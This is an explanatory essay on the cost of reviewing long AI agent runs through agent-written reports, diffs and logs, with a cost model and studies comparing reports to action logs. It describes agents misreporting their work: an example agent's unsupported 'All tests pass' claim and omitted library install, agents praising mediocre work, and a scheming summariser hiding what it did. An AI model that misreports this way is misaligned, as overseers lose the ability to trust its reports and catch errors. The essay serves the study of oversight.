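# Agent-written summaries and diffs as a way to cut the cost of reviewing long agent runs

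## What reviewers of a long agent run are given to read

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. When the agent stops, the person responsible for the work usually reads a short summary that the agent wrote of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes it as ordinary for a developer to come back to this message, perhaps glance at the changed code, and move on. The changed code appears as a diff, in which ordinary software lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file.

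Programmers described their changes to colleagues and compared versions of files long before agents existed, but a few paragraphs now have to summarize much more work. Tasks for the coding agent Codex typically took between 1 and 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) gave advice on jobs that could run for days or weeks. In August 2026, a team at Anthropic set its Claude agents to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents worked largely on their own for eleven days, while people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Reading every step of a run that long would take a reviewer a great deal of time.

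### One small task, from request to report

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a shop's invoice export, which drops customers with accented letters in their names. The agent searches the project for the export code, opens two files and reproduces the fault with a throwaway script. Then it changes how the program opens the customer file and runs the full set of tests. Two tests in the payments code fail, so the agent undoes the change. It then changes the function that tidies up names instead, and installs a newer version of a text-handling library on the machine because the new code needs it. The script now prints the accented names. The agent runs the tests for the export code, which pass, deletes the script, saves the change and writes to the developer: "The export now keeps customers with accented names. The fault was in the function that tidies up names. All tests pass."

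Everything from the request to that message is one agent run. Each search, edit or command is an action. This run has fourteen actions, while the 5,851 real sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied averaged about sixty. The software around the model records each action in an action log as it happens. The agent does not write the log, so a researcher or a suspicious developer can use it to check what the agent wrote.

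The developer now has to decide whether to accept the work. This is a checkpoint, a point at which a person reviews the work before it continues or goes into use. (Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code also uses "checkpoint" for an automatic snapshot of the files that the user can return to.) The review cost is the time the developer spends at the checkpoint. It doesn't include the harm from whatever the developer misses, which is easy to forget because only the time is part of anyone's working day.

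The message's first two sentences are true. "All tests pass" is an outcome claim, a statement about a result rather than an action. The log does not support it, because the agent ran only the export tests after its last edit. The claim is therefore unfaithful, even if the payments tests would pass. The message also has two omissions, the failed first attempt and the new library. The developer probably doesn't need to know about the failed attempt. The library matters more, because the fix may break on every machine that lacks it.

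### What the agent writes

The closing message is a work report, the agent's prose account of what it did and achieved. It can include information that a list of changed lines doesn't, such as the cause of the fault, the reason for choosing one repair over another, or a doubt about whether the repair is complete, but only if the agent includes it and gets it right. An engineer at Anthropic who built applications with agents over several hours found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when its quality was plainly mediocre. That is one engineer's experience with one family of models, and grading a design is less exact than listing commands, but a work report usually involves some of both.

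A report can at least link to its evidence. When OpenAI launched Codex, it published the model's standing instructions, which told the model to support its final response with links to specific lines of a file or of terminal output. A statement about test results should link to the output of the test command. In the invoice example, clicking the link on "All tests pass" would have shown that only the export tests were run. The developer would still have had to click it and notice that the other tests were missing. OpenAI told users that they must review and validate all the agent's code by hand before using it.

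A pull request is a proposed code change, with a description, submitted for review before it joins a project's shared code. Agents often write the description too. It has to explain what the change is for, because its readers may be colleagues who never saw the original request. It also stays with the change, so someone investigating a fault a year later can read it. The description can report testing, but such a report is no better as evidence than a similar work report. The Codex instructions made it weaker in one respect, because they asked for citations in the final response but excluded them from the body of the pull request message. Other products put the evidence into the pull request. Cursor's *Capabilities*, a documentation page from the maker of a code editor, describes agents that attach screenshots, videos and references to logs, so that a reviewer can check a change without first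 running it on their own machine.

Progress notes are a running record that the agent updates while it works. Anthropic advises scientists to keep them in a file, by convention CHANGELOG.md, that lists the current status, completed tasks, failed approaches and why they failed, tables of accuracy at key points, and known limitations. It considers the failed approaches the most important entry, because without them the next session will try the same approaches again. A sample entry records that one numerical method could not handle an equation and that the agent switched to another, which a reviewer could not learn from the finished code.

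However, the notes are meant primarily to tell a later agent what to do next, and that agent doesn't always need the same information as a person deciding whether to trust the result. Like the report, the notes contain only what the agent chose to record. In the guide's example, Claude spent a few days building a program that predicts the afterglow of the Big Bang. It used an established program as its reference and kept accuracy tables in the notes. Someone else could rerun those comparisons, which makes them much more useful than a line reading "accuracy improved".

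### What software computes

The plain diff for the invoice task would show exactly what changed, which is a few lines in one function. If the agent had also changed the payments code and saved the change, the diff would show that too, however the agent worded its report. This is the main advantage of a diff, which is computed from the saved files rather than written by the agent.

Because the diff compares only the starting and final versions of the project, it leaves out some of what the agent did. The agent undid its first edit and deleted its throwaway script, so neither appears. Running a test normally changes no line of the project, so the diff is the same whether the agent ran all the tests or none. The new library is also missing from the diff because it sits outside the project's files. A developer who reads the diff carefully will see that the code is reasonable, but not that it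 depends on a library missing from everyone else's machine.

What counts as "the result" also depends on which versions of the project a tool compares. According to OpenAI's *Review*, the documentation for the pane in which Codex users inspect changes, the pane works only in projects under Git, the program that most software teams use to store successive versions of their files. By default it shows all uncommitted changes, meaning those not yet saved to the project's history, whether the agent, the user or someone else made them. The diff therefore does not by itself separate the agent's edits from anyone else's. The user can widen the view to everything on the current branch or narrow it to the agent's latest turn. The setting matters a lot for a long run, because an agent that commits after every unit of work, as Anthropic recommends, leaves little or nothing in the default view.

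Claude Code also tracks the edits that the agent makes with its file-editing tools, so that they can be undone. According to Anthropic, it does not track files that a shell command modifies, and it usually does not capture edits by subagents, the helper agents to which the main agent hands part of a job. A list of changes built from these records alone could miss a file that only a shell command had changed. Anthropic tells users to keep relying on Git for permanent history.

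A structured diff starts from the same computed lines, which a program or a model then groups, ranks or annotates by purpose or risk. Codex offers a simple version. If the user asks for a code review, the comments appear next to the lines they concern. This is unnecessary for a change of a few lines, but it gives the reviewer somewhere to start in a change of several thousand. The lines remain exact, but the grouping and comments are judgements, and a reviewer who trusts a "low risk" label may skip an important line. A structured diff also doesn't show the attempts the agent abandoned or the tests it never ran.

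Agents also work on things other than code, such as shopping carts, customer records, folders of documents and server settings. A program can compute a diff for these too if it can take snapshots before and after the run. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a diff would have helped. Participants used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser, and one task was to put a pizza in an online cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The on-screen text log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Accepting a wrong result because the account of it looks sound is called overreliance. A list of the cart's contents before and after the run would have exposed the error immediately.

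Comparing snapshots from before and after a run shows only changes to what the snapshots cover. For example, before-and-after listings of a folder will not show that the agent emailed one of the documents to a customer. On a busy system, other people change records while the agent is working, and their changes appear in the comparison too.

### How products present finished work

In its announcement of Antigravity, a platform for coding with agents, Google (2025) argued under the heading "Verify with Artifacts, not logs" that delegation needs trust and that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious. Antigravity's agents therefore produce "artifacts" such as task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, which are meant to let a person verify the agent's logic at a glance. According to Google's tutorial *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, the user gets an implementation plan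 and a task list before any code, diffs as the agent writes the code, and at the end a "walkthrough" that summarises how the agent checked the result. The user can comment on these as in a shared document, and can also accept all the code changes with one button, without looking into the details.

Google's announcement calls the screenshots and walkthroughs "necessary and sufficient" context for reviewing and validating the work, but gives no measurements to support the claim. A screenshot is harder to get wrong than a sentence because the software captures what is on the screen, but someone still has to choose when to take it. The engineer at Anthropic had one agent build a tool for making video games. At first the application looked much as expected, and the game's characters appeared on the screen, but they did not respond to any key. A reviewer would have seen this fault in a recording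 of someone trying to play, but not in a screenshot.

GitHub, by contrast, has tried to keep the log close to the summary. Since March 2026, each commit by its Copilot agent has carried a permanent link to the session's full log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The log covers the agent's reasoning and the tools it used, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. A reviewer of the invoice fix could follow the link and find the command that installed the library. Reading the log of a run of several hours would be tedious for most people, and GitHub has since added tools, described in *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026), that let a reviewer ask a chatbot what changed, what the agent validated and why. The answer is another summary by a model, but it is based on the log and the reviewer chooses the question.

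### Summaries that agents write for themselves

Long runs also produce a kind of summary that has little to do with review. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a long run fills it. In compaction, as the engineer at Anthropic describes it, the system replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that the same agent can carry on. Alternatively, a fresh agent starts with an empty window and a handoff file from its predecessor. In both cases, the reader is a model. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted summary, which its documentation, *Compaction*, describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

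Memory summaries save space in the agent's context but don't directly save the reviewer time, so the case for faster review depends on the accounts that people read. Memory summaries can still affect those accounts. An agent that has compacted its history may write its final report from whatever the compaction kept, unless it goes back to the full transcript, which Anthropic says remains available in Claude Code. Progress notes serve both the agent and people, and they matter for review to the extent that a person uses them to judge the work.

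Most of the evidence on how well agents' accounts of their work serve reviewers comes from coding, where tests, diffs and logs are unusually common. It may not apply to an agent that books travel or edits contracts. In coding, these accounts appeal because a three-sentence summary takes as long to read after fourteen thousand actions as after fourteen. Does the reviewer's time per checkpoint really stay the same as runs get longer, and how many errors go unnoticed when reviewers rely on these accounts?

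## How review cost grows with run length when the summary stays short

In a simple model, review time can stay flat as runs get longer while the cost of what the reviewer misses keeps rising. All the numbers are assumed for easy arithmetic, so the model illustrates a mechanism but cannot show how large the effect is in practice.

### A model with assumed numbers

Review time in the model has three parts. The reviewer takes a fixed amount of time to recall the task and open the project, then reads the summary, then checks some of its claims. Checking time is the number of claims checked multiplied by the time per check. If getting started takes five minutes, reading the summary takes two, and the reviewer checks two claims at four minutes each, the review takes 5 + 2 + (2 × 4) = 15 minutes.

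The expected loss is the number of consequential decisions that never reach the reviewer, times the average harm of each. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes consequential decisions as choices that affect a task's goals or constraints, or how someone should interpret its outcome. For example, an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset changes the population that the analysis describes. That may be reasonable, but the user would probably want to know. In the invoice example, installing the new library was a consequential decision, unlike opening a file. If nine in ten of these decisions are harmless and the tenth takes ten hours to fix, the average harm is one hour per missing decision.

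Finally, suppose that the agent makes one consequential decision every 50 actions and that its summary has room for four of them. Suppose also that the reviewer correctly handles every decision the summary mentions, which is a generous assumption.

| Actions in the run | Consequential decisions | In the summary | Missing | Review time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 minutes | none |
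| 400 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 15 minutes | 4 hours |
| 1,600 | 32 | 4 | 28 | 15 minutes | 28 hours |

Everything fits in the summary until the run reaches 200 actions. After that, every 50 more actions add an hour of expected loss but no review time. Expected loss grows proportionally faster than run length, so a run of 1,600 actions, which is four times as long as one of 400, has seven times the expected loss. The reviewer spends 15 minutes on each run and has no obvious way to notice the difference.

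A reviewer could instead read the whole action log. At an assumed 15 seconds per action, this would add 25 minutes to the review of the shortest run, 100 minutes at 400 actions and nearly seven hours at 1,600. Under the assumed harm, it would still save more time than it takes in the two longer runs. The case for reading the log gets stronger as runs lengthen. At 400 actions, it is worthwhile if a missing decision wastes more than 25 minutes on average, and at 1,600 actions, if it wastes more than about 14. These figures overstate the benefit of reading the log, though, since few people would stay alert through 1,600 entries.

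The model takes the spacing of checkpoints as given, with one review at the end of the run. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, instead look for the review schedule that minimizes the sum of the finished work's misalignment and the cost of the reviews. They assume that the agent's error grows with the time since the last review, and that later reviews cost more than early ones. Under these assumptions, the best schedule has frequent reviews at the start, with gaps that never shrink.

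If a short summary made every review take equally little work, there would no longer be a reason to crowd reviews toward the start, and the gaps before the last review would be equal. But Luo and Ding also assume that each review leaves a fixed fraction of the error in the stages it covers. A summary with room for four decisions includes all of them after 100 actions, half after 400 and an eighth after 1,600. Reviews based on short summaries at wide intervals would therefore remove much less of the error than they assume.

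### How many decisions there are, and which ones get in

The rate of one consequential decision per 50 actions is a guess. Sun and colleagues used later complaints from users to find 100 examples of decisions in real coding sessions that deserved a check. They kept at most one complaint per session, so their examples show what such decisions look like but not how common they are.

The assumption that a report has room for four decisions has a better basis. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a median of four claims per report, though almost a third of those claims were about outcomes, so four decisions may be an overestimate. But at the assumed rate, a typical session of about sixty actions contains only about one consequential decision. A four-claim report has room for that, so if a typical report omits it, lack of space is not the reason.

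Many agents don't run long enough to raise the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. At the assumed rate, about one in five ten-step runs would include a consequential decision. The model is more relevant to the other systems, and to the runs of hours or days that companies now advertise.

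The number of decisions in a run may grow more slowly than the number of actions. An agent that renames a field in 800 files may take 1,600 actions, but it makes one or two choices and then repeats them. A short summary can report those choices in full, so the expected loss stays at zero. An agent that spends 1,600 actions designing and building a new service makes new choices throughout. Run length is therefore a rough proxy for the number of *distinct* choices, which determines how much space the summary needs.

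Each decision missing from the summary may also do more harm in a longer run, so the simple model probably understates the loss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes repeated exposure, in which a longer run has more opportunities for an error, from contamination, in which later steps reuse a faulty result. The simple model includes only repeated exposure. If an agent drops the wrong records early on, every later table and chart will contain the mistake, and someone will have to redo them all. If the effort needed to undo a decision grew in proportion to the work built on it, the total loss would grow roughly with the square of the run's length. However, the agent notices and repairs some errors before it stops, which reduces the loss.

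A good summary would also pick the four decisions that matter most, rather than four at random. Suppose only one of the 32 decisions is harmful. A summariser that ranks decisions perfectly will always include it, and the reviewer loses nothing by missing the other 28. A summariser that picks at random will include it one time in eight. The expected loss in a long run therefore depends heavily on how well the agent selects the decisions the reviewer needs to know about.

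There is some evidence that this judgement gets harder as the material grows. Sun and colleagues gave AI monitors records of coding sessions, each cut off just before the user complained, and asked them to identify the decision that needed checking and the evidence for it. Averaged over three models, the monitors found at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. Grouping related evidence before the monitors read it raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 percentage points, less than half of the 25-point gap. An agent summarising its own work might do better than these monitors, which were reading someone else's run, but it faces much the same task when it has to fill four places from 32 candidates.

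### Letting the summary grow

The simplest fix is to let the summary grow with the number of decisions. If four decisions take two minutes to read, 32 take 16 minutes. Reviewing the longest run then takes 29 minutes instead of 15, but the summary includes every decision, which avoids an expected loss of 28 hours.

Condensing the 1,600-action log into a list of 32 decisions cuts the reading time from 400 minutes to 16. Capping the list at four entries cuts it only a little further, to two minutes, and causes all the loss of information. With a thorough summary, review time still grows with the run, but much more slowly than it does with the full log.

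The claims still need checking, and a longer summary has more of them. A reviewer who goes on checking half the entries would check 16 of the 32, which takes over an hour at four minutes each. Checking only two, as before, would make a false claim more likely to get through. Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

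How long each check takes depends on which records the software has kept. Following a link to test output may take a minute, while repeating a test that nobody recorded may take an afternoon. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that in a large organisation's code neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system. The reviewer therefore lacks the necessary evidence unless the surrounding system records it. A company can shorten its summaries and still make reviews take longer if it also discards the records.

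In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring how much more a reviewer learns by reading more of a run's record. Coding agents worked through 37 software repairs, stopping at four fixed checkpoints. A model wrote questions about what had happened in each run, and the same model answered them from records of different lengths. It scored 24% from the latest report alone, which averaged about 2,600 characters, and 52% from all the reports so far, about 6,600 characters. It scored 74% from the text visible in the terminal, about 25,500 characters, and 93% from the complete record of 167,000 characters, which included the agent's private reasoning.

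At an assumed reading speed of 1,000 characters a minute, a person would need less than seven minutes to read all the reports. Reading the terminal text would take another 19 minutes and add 22 percentage points, and reading the complete record would take more than two further hours and add the last 19. These steeply diminishing returns help explain why people stop at the report. However, the readers in the study were models, and the questions covered many facts that a reviewer could safely ignore, so the percentages do not directly measure missed harm.

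A structured summary of about 3,000 characters scored 45% by itself, almost twice as much as the latest report, which was only slightly shorter. The comparison is probably a little unfair, since the agent wrote the report at the end of one phase of the work. Still, the number of decisions that fit in a summary evidently depends on how the agent uses the space as well as on the summary's length.

In the same study, the agents investigated the fault, repaired it, tested the repair and then assessed the remaining risks. The average number of facts that a reader could not recover from their reports rose from 9.4 at the first checkpoint to 19.0, 21.0 and finally 22.3. Of those 22.3 facts, 18.9 came from earlier phases, so later reports mostly did not fill the earlier gaps.

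Measured as a share, the gap in accuracy between the agent, when asked directly, and a reader of its reports rose from 43 percentage points to 47 at the second checkpoint, then fell to 36. A product team that tracked only the share could conclude that its reports were improving while the number of things its reviewers didn't know, which expected loss depends on, was still growing. The four checkpoints do not isolate the effect of length, though, because each involved a different kind of work and the agent was explicitly asked about risks at the last one. Some of the missing facts were also harmless, such as a failed test run that the agent later repeated successfully.

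### Diffs grow with the net change

The length of a diff depends on the net change to the files, not on how many actions the agent took. Suppose a repair changes the same 60 lines whether the agent needed 400 actions or 1,600 to find it. If a reviewer reads ten lines a minute, the diff takes six minutes to read in either case. When the agent builds a new program, though, review time grows with the amount of code it writes, and a 3,000-line diff takes five hours to read.

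Because the diff shows every changed line, the summary can leave out decisions that are visible there. Suppose half of the consequential decisions leave a mark in the saved files. After 400 actions, the diff shows four of the eight decisions, and the summary has room for the other four, such as installing a library on the machine or skipping a test. After 1,600 actions, the diff shows 16 decisions and the summary covers four more, leaving 12 missing instead of 28. This works only if the summary doesn't repeat what the diff already shows. A summary that mostly describes the edited files, which is natural for a coding agent to write, loses much of the benefit.

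It also works only if the reviewer recognises a decision when they see it in the code. Sun and colleagues made 500 small changes to software projects. Each change altered some documented behaviour, but the project's existing tests still passed. One change made a program score answers by similarity of meaning instead of exact match. Such a change may take up a few lines of a diff, and the passing tests give the reviewer no reason to examine those lines closely.

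### Summaries of summaries

Another way to keep the first page short is to nest the summaries. The agent, or a separate model, summarises each stretch of the run, then summarises those summaries, and so on until one page is left. Suppose an important decision has a 90% chance of staying in the summary at each round. The chance that it is still there after three rounds is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With a 99% chance at each round, that figure rises to 97%, and with an 80% chance it falls to 51%.

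If each round of summarising shortens the text tenfold, a run ten times as long needs only one more round, which lowers the share of decisions that survive from 73% to 66%. However, this calculation counts only the decisions that a summariser drops by mistake, and assumes that every page has room for the rest. If 73% of the 32 decisions survived, the top page would have to mention 23 of them. A top page with room for four would omit the other 28, unless the summariser could merge several into one sentence.

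Nesting helps mainly because the reader can open the lower pages. If the bottom layer for the 1,600-action run has eight pages, each covering 200 actions and listing up to four decisions, reading all eight takes 16 minutes. About 29 of the 32 decisions should be there, since each has passed through only one round of summarising. A reader in a hurry can start at the top and follow an interesting entry down to the log. But if the top page omits a decision, the reader has no particular reason to open the page that contains it.

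Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this structure on novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) to study how people could supervise a task too large to check directly. They trained models from the GPT-3 family to summarise short sections of a book and then to summarise the summaries, usually making the text five to ten times shorter each time. Human raters judged each summary against the section or summaries it was written from, without reading the whole book. Collecting the same kind of feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

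The savings came with a loss of information, as the arithmetic predicts. Summaries of whole books received much lower ratings than the individual steps, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. Raters at the upper levels could not see the problem, since a summary can be faithful to the text below it even when that text has already lost something. When a model answered questions about the books from the summaries alone, it did better with a collection of lower-level summaries than with the single top one. Today's models would drop fewer details than the outdated ones tested, but the top summary would still have the same limited space.

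Wu and colleagues also found that nested summaries can miss major themes built up from many small details. A novel may develop a love affair or a resentment through details that are each too minor to appear in a chapter summary. An agent could similarly loosen the pass mark slightly in each of 20 tests. No single change would be important enough to include on a short page, and all 20 might never appear together in the summariser's input. However, because the tree keeps its lower pages, a reader who doubts a statement at the top can trace it back to the original text.

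### An experiment with invented languages

In 2026, researchers tested how much a strong model could convey of what it had learned in a very short summary. They were thinking of a person who must decide whether a new AI system is safe to release after agents have produced, say, 10,000 pieces of research on the question, which is more than anyone could read. In place of the research, they used 48 artificial languages with grammar rules drawn from a database of real languages.

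For each language, a strong model received a glossary and 100 phrases with their English translations. It had to work out the grammar and write a summary within a token limit (tokens are words or pieces of words). A weaker model, standing in for the human overseer, received the glossary and the summary, then either translated 40 new phrases or judged whether a proposed translation was correct. The strong models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and the weaker models were Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

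Gemma translated 43% of the new phrases correctly with Opus's 150-token summary and 40% with all 100 worked examples, a difference within the margin of error. With both, it reached 50%. The summary was also more useful than the complete list of true grammar rules, apparently because Opus had phrased the rules in a way that Gemma could apply. So a short summary can help its reader as much as the full record, and sometimes more.

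Judging translations is closer to a reviewer's job than producing them. Each wrong translation used the right vocabulary but broke one grammar rule. Gemma's accuracy rose with the summary's token limit, then levelled off at around 300 tokens, with a maximum of 77%. It again did better with the summary than with the 100 examples. Qwen could not use the summary to translate, but with the 150-token version it judged translations correctly 64% of the time, compared with 51% from the glossary alone. This is encouraging for reviewers who could not have done the agent's work themselves, though Gemma still got nearly a quarter of its judgements wrong with the best summary.

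Being good at the task did not make a model good at summarising it. With the examples, Sonnet translated 93% of phrases correctly and Opus 99%. Yet Sonnet's best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 worked examples, while Opus's helped as much as all 100. If this holds for agents more generally, a company cannot assume that an agent that programs well also writes informative reports, and would have to test the reports separately.

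The experiment is also close to a best case for a short summary, because each language had a small set of rules. The one language that the researchers set out in full had five. A thousand more examples would have followed the same five rules without making the summary longer. The run that renames a field in 800 files is similar, but a run with 32 unrelated decisions has no such pattern to extract. The researchers said that they were mainly interested in general rules rather than individual facts, whereas a reviewer often needs an individual fact, such as that the agent deleted a particular table.

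As the token limit tightened, the summarisers at first kept the same rules and worded them more briefly, but below 150 tokens every model began to leave rules out. Opus was the best at keeping the rules that applied to the most phrases. That priority is sensible for translation, where a rare exception seldom matters, but it could be wrong for a review, since an agent may do something dangerous only once. Opus also rarely saved space by omitting what its reader already knew. When told that the reader had a particular rule right, it dropped that rule in only two of the 48 languages.

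The researchers then corrupted some of the examples by randomly changing the word order. When the evidence conflicted, Opus often declined to state a word order, while Sonnet kept stating one even when half the examples were wrong. But the corrupted examples were inconsistent with each other, which gave a careful summariser reason for doubt. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems with the same weights, data and training may produce more closely correlated work than people do. If every faulty example had used the same wrong word order, a summariser might have reported it confidently, and a reader could not have detected the error from the summary.

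The researchers assume that the summariser is not scheming, or secretly working against the person it reports to, and they say the method does not help if it is. A model that can judge which 150 tokens will be most useful to a reader could presumably also judge what to leave out. For an honest agent, researchers can measure how much of its work reaches the report by comparing reports with action logs.

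## What work reports leave out, measured against action logs

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the agent's last message with the action log in more than 5,000 real coding sessions and found that the average message mentioned about one action in eleven. That figure mostly reflects how short the messages are. It doesn't measure how often a report left out something the developer needed to know, which determines the expected loss.

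### Where the sessions came from

The sessions come from a public corpus that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues describe in *SWE-chat* (2026). They gathered it from public code repositories whose developers had chosen to install Entire, an open-source tool that saves conversations with coding agents alongside the resulting code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the first release, from April 2026, which has 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories and 355,942 actions. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

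These developers were working on their own projects, so the reports come from ordinary use rather than a test. But early adopters of a new tool may not be typical, and the corpus has no private company code. Some of the worst sessions are probably missing too, because a session never reaches the public repository if the developer discards all the agent's work.

For each session, the two researchers assembled a plan, an action log and a work report. The plan came from the agent's task lists and from passages describing its next steps. The report was the agent's last text message. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the prose into planned steps and separate claims. The researchers then sorted the steps, claims and actions into six broad types, such as reading, writing and executing commands.

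### Scoring a small session

The omission score is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim refers to ÷ all actions)

In the invoice example, the agent took fourteen actions and made three claims. "The export now keeps customers with accented names" refers to the last run of the throwaway script, the sentence about the fault to the edit of the function that tidies names, and "All tests pass" to the run of the export tests. The omission score is therefore 1 − 3/14, or 0.79. The unfaithful claim about the tests counts as much as the true ones because the score measures only whether the report refers to an action.

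Recoverability measures how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. A model reads only the report and lists the types of action it implies. The researchers compare that list with the log using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong entries and missing ones:

F1 = 2 × correct entries ÷ (entries listed + actions in the log)

A reader of the invoice report might infer one edit and two commands. All three are correct, so the score is 2 × 3 ÷ (3 + 14), or 0.35. The reader doesn't have to say which file the agent edited or which commands it ran.

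The "repair" index has nothing to do with repairing code. It measures whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did:

repair = (reported steps found in the plan − reported steps found in the log) ÷ all reported steps

The steps must appear in the same order, though other steps can come between them. Formally, each count is the length of the longest common subsequence of the two lists. A related score, divergence, is the share of planned steps that are missing from the log or appear there out of order.

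Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and test the edit. It reads and edits the file, then stops and reports that it edited the file and tested the edit. One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so divergence is 0.33. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the repair index is (2 − 1) ÷ 2, or 0.5. A negative repair index would mean that the report was closer to the log than to the plan.

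| Score | Sessions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 5,115 | 0.906 | 0.949 |
| Recoverability (F1) | 5,289 | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| Divergence | 2,646 | 0.357 | 0.333 |
| Repair | 2,327 | 0.105 | 0 |

The number of sessions varies from score to score because each score needs different records. More than half of the sessions had no plan that the researchers could extract.

### Why the omission score is so high

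The median session had 59 actions. Each claim can match at most one action, so a report with the median four claims must leave at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, of the actions unmatched. If three of the four claims match different actions, the unmatched share is 0.949, the median that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. A typical report therefore refers to nearly as many actions as the method allows for its length.

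The one-action limit is especially unfair to repetitive work. One sentence can fully describe the 1,600-action run that renames a field in 800 files, but it would match only one action and get almost the worst possible score, 0.999.

Recoverability has a similar problem. A reader who correctly infers four actions out of 59 scores 0.13, close to the observed median of 0.14. The researchers noticed this limit in an alternative formula for repair and rejected that formula as their main measure, but the same arithmetic applies to recoverability. They also told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken, whereas a developer would assume, usually correctly, that the agent read a file before editing it.

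A good summary should leave out most of what happened. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used a model to compare 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with the summaries clinicians wrote from them. The summaries directly stated the content of only 5.9% of the sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5%. If only direct statements count, the clinicians omitted 94% of the record. Hospital notes are repetitive, and a sentence isn't equivalent to an agent's action, but the comparison shows that a competent summary can have an omission score above 0.9.

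The omission score could improve when a report gets worse. If the agent also wrote in the invoice report that it searched the project and opened two named files, the score would fall from 0.79 to 0.57. The developer would have more to read and still wouldn't know about the new library.

### Omission in longer sessions

In the researchers' statistical model, the number of actions and the number of claims each predicted the omission score, while the number of turns did not. The researchers didn't report how much the score changed with each additional action, but lower scores tended to come from sessions with short logs.

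The omission score's formula makes some increase almost inevitable as runs get longer. A four-claim report must score at least 0.80 on a run of 20 actions, 0.99 on 400 and 0.9975 on 1,600. From 400 to 1,600 actions, the minimum score barely changes, while the minimum number of unmentioned actions rises from 396 to 1,596. Neither the omission score nor a median claim count shows whether reports on longer runs include enough extra claims to keep up with the consequential decisions, which a reviewer would want to know.

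A more basic problem with applying the result to long runs is that the study compares all the actions in a session with only the last message. A session is a whole conversation, which can contain several agent runs. The April version of *SWE-chat* had about 6,000 sessions and more than 63,000 user prompts, or roughly ten prompts per session, with five or six actions per prompt.

Suppose a developer asks for ten changes, and for each one the agent takes six actions and reports them in four claims. The developer reads 40 claims about 60 actions, but the study would count only the last four claims and give the session an omission score of at least 0.93. Scoring each report against its own six actions could give a figure as low as 0.33.

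An agent's last message may not describe the main work. In the larger September release of the corpus, Baumann and colleagues found that the last actions before an agent's reply were most often version-control commands, such as commits or pushes. A developer who ends a session by asking the agent to commit its work will probably get a message about the commit.

The average of ten prompts per session probably overstates how often people gave instructions. SALT-NLP's *Dataset Card for SWE-chat* lists separate labels for users' messages and text inserted by software. Yet *RealSWE* (2026) found that more than half of the first recorded user requests in the same 5,851 sessions were text from agents or tools. If the same is true of later prompts, the corpus has fewer, longer runs than the raw prompt count suggests. A few very long conversations could also be raising the average.

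Still, earlier messages contain a lot of information. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a model answered more than twice as many questions correctly when given all the agent's reports instead of only the latest one. Counting every message in SWE-chat would probably lower the omission score, though each claim could still count for only one action.

Most of the runs were also short. In the September release, the median Claude Code turn, from a prompt to the agent's reply, took about 20 seconds, and nine in ten took less than a minute and a half. A session with many actions is therefore often a series of short turns rather than one long run. The study provides little evidence about cases where a developer leaves an agent alone for eight hours and comes back to one message.

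### Which results survive the matching errors

To calculate omission, the researchers had to decide which action each claim referred to. Simple rules, such as searching the log for a file name mentioned in the claim, settled 45% of the verdicts. Haiku settled most of the rest and also judged whether the log supported each claim.

The researchers then labeled 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's labels. They marked 36% of the claims as supported by the log, while the model marked 67%. The labels matched for 56% of the claims, compared with about 45% expected by chance at those rates. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.185. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate of how many claims were false.

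The paper argues that the omission result holds because a lenient model credits reports with too many actions and so understates omission. This is mostly right, although the hand check tested whether the log supported a claim rather than whether the model had picked the right action. The stronger reason is that matching has little effect on the average omission score. A four-claim report on 59 actions must score between 0.93 and 1 even if the model gets every match wrong.

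Recoverability, divergence and repair don't use the claim matches, so the poor agreement doesn't affect them. But divergence and repair do depend on Haiku's reading of the plans. The researchers checked 50 passages by hand and found that the agent had stated 81% of the steps Haiku extracted. In 41 of the passages, Haiku caught every clearly stated intention. That is accurate enough to look for broad patterns, but not to rely on the score for a particular session.

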